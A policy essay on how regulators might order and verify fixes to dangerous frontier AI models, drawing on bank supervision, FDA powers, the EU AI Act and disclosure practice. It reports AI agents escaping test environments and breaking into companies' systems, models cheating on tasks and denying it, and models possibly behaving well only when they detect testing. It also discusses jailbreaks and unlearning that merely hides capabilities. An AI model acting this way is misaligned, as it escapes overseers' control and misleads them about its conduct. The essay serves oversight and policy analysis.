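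The content of the findings was probably as much of a problem as the speed. In many of them, examiners asked SVB to improve its procedures, and few dealt directly with the danger of holding so many long-term bonds. Examiners did not issue a finding on how the bank modelled its interest-rate risk until November 2022. In April of that year, when the model showed the bank breaching its own limits, managers had already changed the assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. This lowered the reported risk, although the bank still held the same bonds.

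### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The agencies have since moved to narrow what examiners may demand. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would let examiners issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of banking law, or for a practice that departs from accepted standards of prudence and could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the insurance fund at material risk. Examiners could still suggest other improvements, but the bank would be free to ignore them. Effective January 2026, the OCC also dropped the fixed examination requirements for community banks that were set by its own policy rather than by statute.

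Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, gave similar instructions at the Federal Reserve. She told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documents. They were also to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it had fixed a problem, provided the audit department had a satisfactory rating. She planned to cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

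The SVB case can support the new approach. A bank with 31 findings may spend its time on the 25 that are easiest to close, and examiners who write many findings about committees and paperwork have less time to look at the bonds. A clear standard also gives a bank grounds to object if it thinks an examiner is wrong. Bankers had complained for years that they had to treat examiners' preferences as law.

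The case against the changes also draws on SVB. Weak management usually comes before losses, so an examiner who must show likely financial harm may have to wait until the harm is close. Federal Reserve staff already felt they needed more evidence before acting, and the new standard requires even more. Barr, who stayed on as a governor, warned in November 2025 that weaker supervision would let problems grow until they were harder to fix. A smaller staff will probably make this worse.

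The narrower standard seems sensible for deciding which problems a bank must fix first, but risky as a limit on what examiners can require at all. The same choice would arise in AI if an evaluator found that a developer had no reliable way to notice when its agents left a test environment. Even if nobody had been hurt yet and the evaluator couldn't estimate how likely harm was, few people would want the repair to be optional.

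### What the FDA can order after approval

Drug regulators got comparable powers fairly late. When a trial linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, the FDA negotiated with the drug's maker, Merck, for more than a year over how the label should describe the risk. The label changed in 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require new studies of a drug already on sale, order safety changes to its label and impose special conditions on its use. A company that receives notice of a label change has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the change is unnecessary. If the two sides can't agree, the FDA can order the change and fine a company that refuses.

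A study takes longer than a label change and is harder to check. Woloshin and colleagues (2017), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, followed 614 studies that companies owed the FDA on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed roughly half and had not started a fifth. Some of the studies were voluntary commitments and some had distant deadlines, so not every unfinished study was a broken order. Still, once a drug is selling, its maker has little reason to hurry a study that could only reduce sales. An AI developer ordered to "investigate" a dangerous behaviour would have just as little reason to hurry, unless something it wants, such as permission to release the next version, depended on the answer.

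### The steps in EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an AI regulator the range of powers that bank supervisors have. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over the model. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

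Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of scientists can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all members to support an alert, so 31 of the 60 have to agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until that information arrives. The Commission can use its other powers without waiting for an alert.

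Article 91 also lets the Office request documents and information. A request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model, or have outside experts do so, if the information isn't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

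In July 2026, the Commission set out what this access involves in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

Before requesting access or a fix, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under Article 93, the developer can offer commitments during this dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The arrangement also resembles a consent order. The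 developer knows its own system and can probably suggest a better repair than an official could, but it will naturally suggest one that is cheap for it.

If dialogue fails or the Commission skips it, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with general duties such as documentation, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

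Read literally, the Act makes it easier for the Commission to justify withdrawing a model than requesting that its developer reduce a risk. A request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. If UK AISI sent the Commission its report on Harrow's hospital jailbreak, that could start an inquiry, but the Commission would need its own evaluation before it could demand a patch on this ground. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably be unwise to rely on the literal reading, because EU courts generally require official measures to be proportionate.

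*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

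This could take a long time, since neither the Act nor the July regulation limits how long an evaluation or a dialogue may last. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the pace. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for large platforms. It took two years to impose the first fine, which is long enough for most frontier models to become obsolete.

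The July regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. This is the Commission's fastest power, but it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, and Article 93 does not mention it. A developer would very likely challenge it in court.

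### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission could begin using these powers on 2 August 2026. By the next day, it had a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers, a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate of Oxford) and a notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters some of these were about how developers stop people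 or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The last question comes close to a duty to respond, at least once, for the companies that received it.

Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some leading developers with which it was already in close contact. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but it put firms with a good informal relationship under less legal pressure to answer fully.

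Incidents over the summer made that arrangement harder to keep up. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins the same month. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

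Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it found that the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. In its requests to the most advanced developers, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models can't escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

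By early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So in the first four months, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions in these cases.

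The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act allows this. The exemption also matters for outside evaluation, because many dangerous-capability findings come from tests on models that are not yet on sale. If it covers all such testing, the Commission may have to wait for a release before it can order a fix.

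Staffing is the other limit. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the evaluation unit. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

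Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right given the workload. The August requests also covered copyright, on which the Commission questioned more than 30 companies, and reviewing the replies takes staff time.

### Testing whether the fix worked

An AI developer can accidentally make a model look safer without removing the dangerous behaviour, much as Silicon Valley Bank lowered its reported risk without selling any bonds. The developer might train the model to refuse the exact prompts in the evaluator's report, then run those prompts again and find that they all fail. The model may still respond to the same request in another language or split over several messages. Engineers can't yet confirm that a dangerous behaviour is gone by reading a model's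 weights, so the only practical check is to attack the model again.

Confirming that a fix worked takes many attempts. Harrow's model broke into the simulated hospital in seven of ten attempts. Suppose Harrow patches the model and the next ten attempts all fail. That would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because a jailbreak that still worked one time in five would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success.

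Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because if each try is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Harrow can lower those odds by closing accounts that keep trying, so the retest should cover its monitoring as well as the model. Anthropic's figure for the repaired Fable 5 covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so customers can infer little from it about other techniques.

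In a good retest, the evaluator repeats the original attack to check that the patch works as the developer says. Testers who had no part in designing the patch then look for variations of the attack, with a fixed amount of time and computing power so that the result can be compared with the first one. They also run a sample of ordinary requests, because a filter that blocks every question about computer networks would pass the attack tests but make the product useless to people who defend hospitals from cyberattacks.

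If the order requires the developer to remove a capability, and not just block access to it, the evaluator has to try to bring it back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied several methods meant to make models forget particular facts. They then retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. This restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Hiding it may be enough for a model on a company's own servers, since customers can't usually retrain it freely, but not if the developer plans to publish the weights.

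A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI could not rule this out in its replays of the July incident. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using new scenarios that resemble real work and keeping them from the developer until the retest is over. The Commission's power to have logging switched off would help, because a developer that can read the test questions in the logs could train on them, even unintentionally.

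Who does the retest matters as much as how it is done. The Federal Reserve's new policy of relying on banks' internal auditors saves examiners' time and works if the auditors are good. At SVB, examiners didn't conclude that internal audit was weak until May 2022, less than a year before the bank failed. A developer's own safety team should test a fix first, but the order should leave the final test to someone who doesn't answer to the executive waiting to launch.

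An order that includes the retest also defines in advance what counts as a fix. The order might give Harrow 14 days to block this jailbreak and others that disguise the same kind of request, and require it to stop the model from working on computer networks in the meantime. Harrow would have to give the evaluator the version it intended to release and the access needed to test it. The order would end if the evaluator's 300 attempts and a week of expert attacks all failed, and ordinary customers could still do their work. If an attack succeeded, the restriction would stay and Harrow would get a new deadline.

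Developers change their models often, and a later update can undo a repair. The EU's procedural rules partly address this by letting the Commission reopen a closed case if a measure turns out not to work, the developer breaks a binding commitment, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The order should therefore require Harrow to rerun the automated part of the test on every new version for as long as the model is on sale, and to send the evaluator the results, including any failures.

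## Publishing the finding and naming the developer

Only a body with legal authority can order a developer to fix a model, but anyone who has tested a model can publish the result and name the developer, unless a contract forbids it. Naming the developer changes its conduct only if some readers can make trouble for the company, or if the company expects them to.

### Who can put pressure on a developer

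A business that rents a model over the internet can usually switch to a competitor's easily, so developers have reason to worry about what customers read. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A firm that buys a coding agent will object if the agent cheats on its work, but has much less reason to care that the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital. Someone planning such an attack is also a potential customer, and may be looking for a model with weak safeguards.

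Investors can react within hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. But investors were mainly worried about Google falling behind Microsoft, not about safety, and that worry may even push a developer to release models sooner.

Insurers could charge more to a developer with bad test results, as they do to the owner of a building without sprinklers. So far, some have preferred to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, the company that writes much of the standard wording for American business insurance introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

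A published finding can also help someone who sues a developer, because it is evidence that the company knew or should have known about the danger. But lawsuits take years, and the victim of a cyberattack would first have to show which model the attacker used. Rivals can act faster, by quoting a bad score to the developer's customers and quietly running the same test on their own models. Legislators can demand answers or change the law, as Congress eventually did after the NTSB's recommendations on trains and duck boats.

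All of these routes exist for AI developers, though those through insurers and courts are still weak. The best study of public naming suggests another route, through the company's own workers.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever a fine reached a set amount. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* gives the threshold as $40,000 and says OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

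The threshold made it possible to measure the effect of publicity. A factory with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first got a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared other workplaces after fines just above and just below the line. Where OSHA had issued a release, other employers broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Among workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, inspectors later found 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release.

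The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers, who might complain, demand changes or leave. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson accepted that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

The study's design is strong, but its result is about a particular kind of publicity. OSHA named employers after inspecting and fining them, so readers learned of an official violation, not just a tester's opinion. Neighbouring employers also knew that OSHA could inspect them next, whereas UK AISI has no power to inspect a developer that reads about a competitor. And the main effect was on employers that OSHA hadn't named. Any large industry has thousands of these, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers.

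AI researchers are hard to replace, so they may have even more influence over their employers than factory workers do. But factory workers who object to a missing guard on a machine are protecting themselves. AI researchers would have to act on principle, because a model that can attack hospitals is no more dangerous to its developer's staff than to anyone else.

### What restaurant grades did

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in a 2003 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hygiene scores had not affected a restaurant's revenue before the grades were posted, but afterwards an A grade raised revenue by about 5%. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%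 relative to the rest of California. The study became a standard example of how simple public information can protect people.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital figures, adding more years of data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When they applied the original method to those counties, they found the same "effect", although the policy did not exist there.

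Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that further checks supported their conclusion. They conceded, however, that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. The grades may have led restaurant chains to clean up their kitchens in neighbouring counties too, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce much the same pattern. The critics' improved methods lacked the statistical power to detect even a substantial benefit, so nobody knows whether the grades kept people out of hospital.

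There is better evidence that customers notice a bad grade. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions there by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so here the named businesses seem to have changed their behaviour.

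Diners could act on the alert because they were the ones who might get ill. An AI finding probably works the same way when the fault hurts the buyer, as cheating does. The dispute over hospital admissions matters for AI too, because a better score on a published test won't show whether the public is safer.

### Bank ratings and stress tests

Bank supervisors have long refused to publish the ratings examiners give individual banks. If depositors learn that a bank has a poor rating, each has a reason to take money out before the others do. These withdrawals can make the bank fail even if it could otherwise have recovered.

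This has some historical support. From August 1932, American newspapers printed partial lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from a federal emergency lender. Sriya Anbil found, in a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks than from borrowers left off the lists.

Yet regulators do publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In May 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published such estimates for 19 of the largest American banks by name. It found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. These banks had a deadline for raising it, and the government had promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. All but one of the ten had found the money by November. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014),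 in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital but learned from the test how large the shortfalls were.

European regulators had less success in July 2010. Only seven of the 91 banks they tested did not pass. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. Publishing a lenient test gave depositors false comfort and made the next test harder to believe.

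The banks' argument for secrecy doesn't apply to AI developers, because a model does not become more dangerous when customers leave. If half of Harrow's 400 business customers cancelled their contracts over the hospital jailbreak, Harrow would lose money, but attackers would be no more capable than before. The better argument for keeping an AI finding secret is that attackers can read it once it is published.

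### Telling the public without helping attackers

The most dangerous thing an evaluator could publish about Harrow is the exact wording of the jailbreak, which anyone could paste into the model. A description of the general technique would help skilled attackers. Even if the evaluator reported only that the model can break into a hospital network, a criminal would learn which model to rent and that a jailbreak is worth looking for.

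Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how disclosure affects both repairs and attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Information Systems Research*, found that once a software flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) had earlier used decoy computers to record attacks, and found that releasing a repair for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks. Attackers can compare the old and new software to see what changed. Publicity therefore speeds up both repairs and attacks, and the order of events matters a lot.

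The usual compromise is confidential notice with a deadline. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the maker privately and gives it 90 days to fix the flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 flaws under this deadline, and makers fixed about 93% of them. Makers have a reason to meet the deadline because the team will publish even if they aren't ready.

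In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier public notice. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

An evaluator could treat Harrow in much the same way. It would send the company the full prompts on the first day, and within a week announce that it had reported a serious safeguard flaw and state Harrow's deadline. Once a retest showed that the fix worked, it would publish the kind of attack and its success rate of seven in ten, but share the prompts only with vetted researchers. The deadline could be about two weeks, since Harrow can repair the model for every customer at once.

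Publishing a finding is harder for AI than for ordinary software for three reasons. First, jailbreaks can work on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built strings of text that jailbroke open-weight models and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots. An evaluator may therefore have to warn Harrow's competitors before it publishes anything. Second, a dangerous capability has no simple patch, so delaying publication helps only if hospitals or other likely targets get the warning and use the time to prepare. Third, if the developer has published the model's weights, a fix won't reach the copies that people already have.

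If an evaluator publishes how severe a finding is but not the method, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word for the severity. In the dispute over Fable 5, Katie Moussouris could judge Amazon's report only because Anthropic showed it to her. Having a second evaluator check the evidence in confidence would solve most of this problem but would take a few more days.

### What evaluators publish about AI models

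UK AISI publishes a good deal but chooses what to publish and when. In its August incident report, it named Anthropic's model and was frank about its own mistakes. In July it had published tests of cheating on cyber tasks, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. All five frontier models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. These results are useful to anyone who relies on test scores, but they put little pressure on any one company because customers have no better alternative.

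The American centre now publishes much less. On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put Order 14409 into effect. According to Gizmodo, the pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold methods, but not to withhold every result. The order also lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Budd's office argued in its letter that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

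CAISI has made exceptions for Chinese models. On 23 July, it and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese company, had made Kimi K3 available a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The testers told K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

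The assessment is a fair example of publishing how severe a finding is without publishing the method. Defenders can learn from it that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks if somebody gives it a way in. It also states that the simulation had no defenders and included a deliberately planted route. An attacker would learn that K3 doesn't refuse such work, but could have found that out in a few minutes by asking K3 to do it. The assessment names K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but refers to the American models only as a group.

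CAISI now publishes less even about Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that the centre no longer published its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports. The standard the government applies is also hidden. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to hand over key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement in September with the non-profit that had sued for them.

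The security startup Gray Swan has filled part of the gap. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 named models. The tracker includes the methods, but Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so a table that ranked companies instead of models would mislead buyers.

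The tracker's safeguard scores give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 12 tries against Gemini 4 Neon or 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gray Swan hopes that businesses will use the tracker to decide which models to deploy. It gives them figures to compare other than the developers' own. However, Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't show that the scores favour OpenAI.

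### What three states make developers disclose

State laws instead make the developer publish information about itself. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its stricter requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They can leave out details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

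SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that do not identify the companies. A jailbreak that an outside tester finds before anyone is hurt would not normally count as an incident.

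New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers, a trade publication, wrote in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company may release and retire several models between audits.

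These laws help courts and reporters hold a developer to its published safety framework, because a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it has made a false public promise. They do much less to reveal what an outside evaluator found. With only 400 business customers, Harrow would probably fall below the revenue threshold in California and New York. A larger developer in its position could satisfy SB 53 by writing that an outside evaluator had tested the model's safeguards and that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

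### Whether naming has changed a developer's conduct

The clearest evidence comes from an older kind of AI, programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women, but almost no lighter-skinned men. The companies received the results before publication.

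Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 2% and 17%. The researchers also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's was wrong about darker-skinned women 31% of the time, and Kairos's 23%.

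This is good evidence that naming worked, though Amazon and Kairos had no earlier measurement to compare with. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to the published photographs. The repair was fairly cheap and made the product better for paying customers, whereas a safeguard against hacking often makes a model less useful to them.

Public exposure also preceded a change at X, Elon Musk's social network, in January 2026. Users had been using its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. After researchers and reporters documented this, X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked such edits for everyone. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. X was probably responding to the governments at least as much as to the publicity, but without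 the publicity the governments might not have acted so fast.

Kimi K3 is the closest case for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. In his letter, Khanna quoted the finding that its safeguards had not prevented attacks and asked the Commerce Department what it would do about future Chinese models, so the publication had at least reached a legislator. Three months after the assessment, Moonshot announced a new version, K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability further. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

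Removing the material from training was a more useful response than adding refusals, which anyone with the weights can strip out. But Moonshot did not credit the July assessment, and it had other reasons to act. K3 had escaped from another group's test environment in August, according to Khanna's letter. China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware a week before the new model's announcement. Despite the filtering, the new model outperformed its predecessor on the hacking test, so anyone who downloaded it got a better hacking tool than the one the two institutes had warned about.

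## How strong a finding each response needs

The more disruptive a response is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. If an evaluator's finding turns out to be wrong, a letter to the developer wastes a few days of somebody's time. A hold or withdrawal based on the same mistake loses the developer sales and takes a useful model away from people who meant no harm.

### A rule for deciding

A decision-maker should act when the harm that a response can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the response. In symbols, the condition is

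p × h × L × s > C

where p is the probability that the finding is right, h is the chance that the harm then happens, L is the size of the harm, s is the share of it that the response would prevent, and C is the cost of responding. The cost includes the losses of customers, such as hospitals that wanted the model to check their own networks. The share s is easy to forget. It is small if attackers can get the same help from another model.

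Regulators routinely put a dollar value on preventing deaths, though this may seem callous. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at more than $13 million when it compares a safety rule's benefits with its costs.

While the evidence is weak, the decision-maker should also prefer steps that can be undone. A hold can end next week, though the lost sales may not come back. Nobody can take back a model's weights, or the wording of a jailbreak, once they are public.

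### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of new frontier models have a certain dangerous capability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the capability, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 models without it. So 67 models test positive, and each has about a 27% chance of having the capability (18 out of 67). Many people would guess 90%, because they overlook how many models without the capability could be flagged by mistake.

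A second evaluator then runs a different, equally accurate test on the 67 flagged models. It flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous ones and two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The probability that a model flagged twice has the capability is therefore about 87%.

Suppose also that releasing a model with this capability carries a 10% chance of a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. Holding the release until the developer has built better safeguards would cost $300 million. Assume for simplicity that the hold would prevent all of that loss. After one positive result, the hold averts 27% of $2 billion, or about $540 million, so it is worth the cost. But if weaker models that anyone can use already create four fifths of the danger, the hold averts only about $107 million, which is less than it costs.

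| Test results | Probability of the capability | Harm a hold averts | The same, if weaker models supply four fifths of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | $40 million | $8 million |
| One clean | 0.2% | $4 million | $1 million |
| One positive | 27% | $540 million | $107 million |
| One positive, then one clean | 4% | $74 million | $15 million |
| Two positive | 87% | $1.7 billion | $347 million |

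The comparison with weaker models changes the answer by a factor of five, while the second test changes it by a factor of about three. The comparison also often takes less work, since the evaluator only has to give the same tasks to models already on sale. An evaluator with time for only one of the two should usually choose the comparison.

After one positive result, the decision-maker can also impose a short hold while somebody runs the second test. Suppose this costs $30 million. The second test is positive about 28% of the time, and the full hold follows. Otherwise, the probability that the model is dangerous drops below 4% and the developer launches it. Going straight to the full hold gains about $240 million on average, after subtracting its cost. Retesting first gains about $370 million, even allowing for the dangerous models that the second test misses, because nearly three quarters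 of the models flagged once are harmless and most of them avoid the full hold.

Retesting isn't always worth it. If weaker models account for four fifths of the danger, the short hold is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $13 million.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Nobody has counted how many frontier models have a given dangerous capability, so in practice the 2% would be a guess. With the other numbers unchanged, one positive result justifies the hold only if the true rate is above about 1%. A decision-maker who can't estimate the rate can still work out this break-even figure and ask experts whether they think the true rate is above it, which is much easier to answer than a request for an exact probability.

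The 87% also depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If two laboratories use the same questions or grading software, a harmless model that wrongly tests positive at one will often do so at the other. If the chance of that is 50%, two positive results raise the probability only to about 40%. A second test adds most when a different team designs it around a different method.

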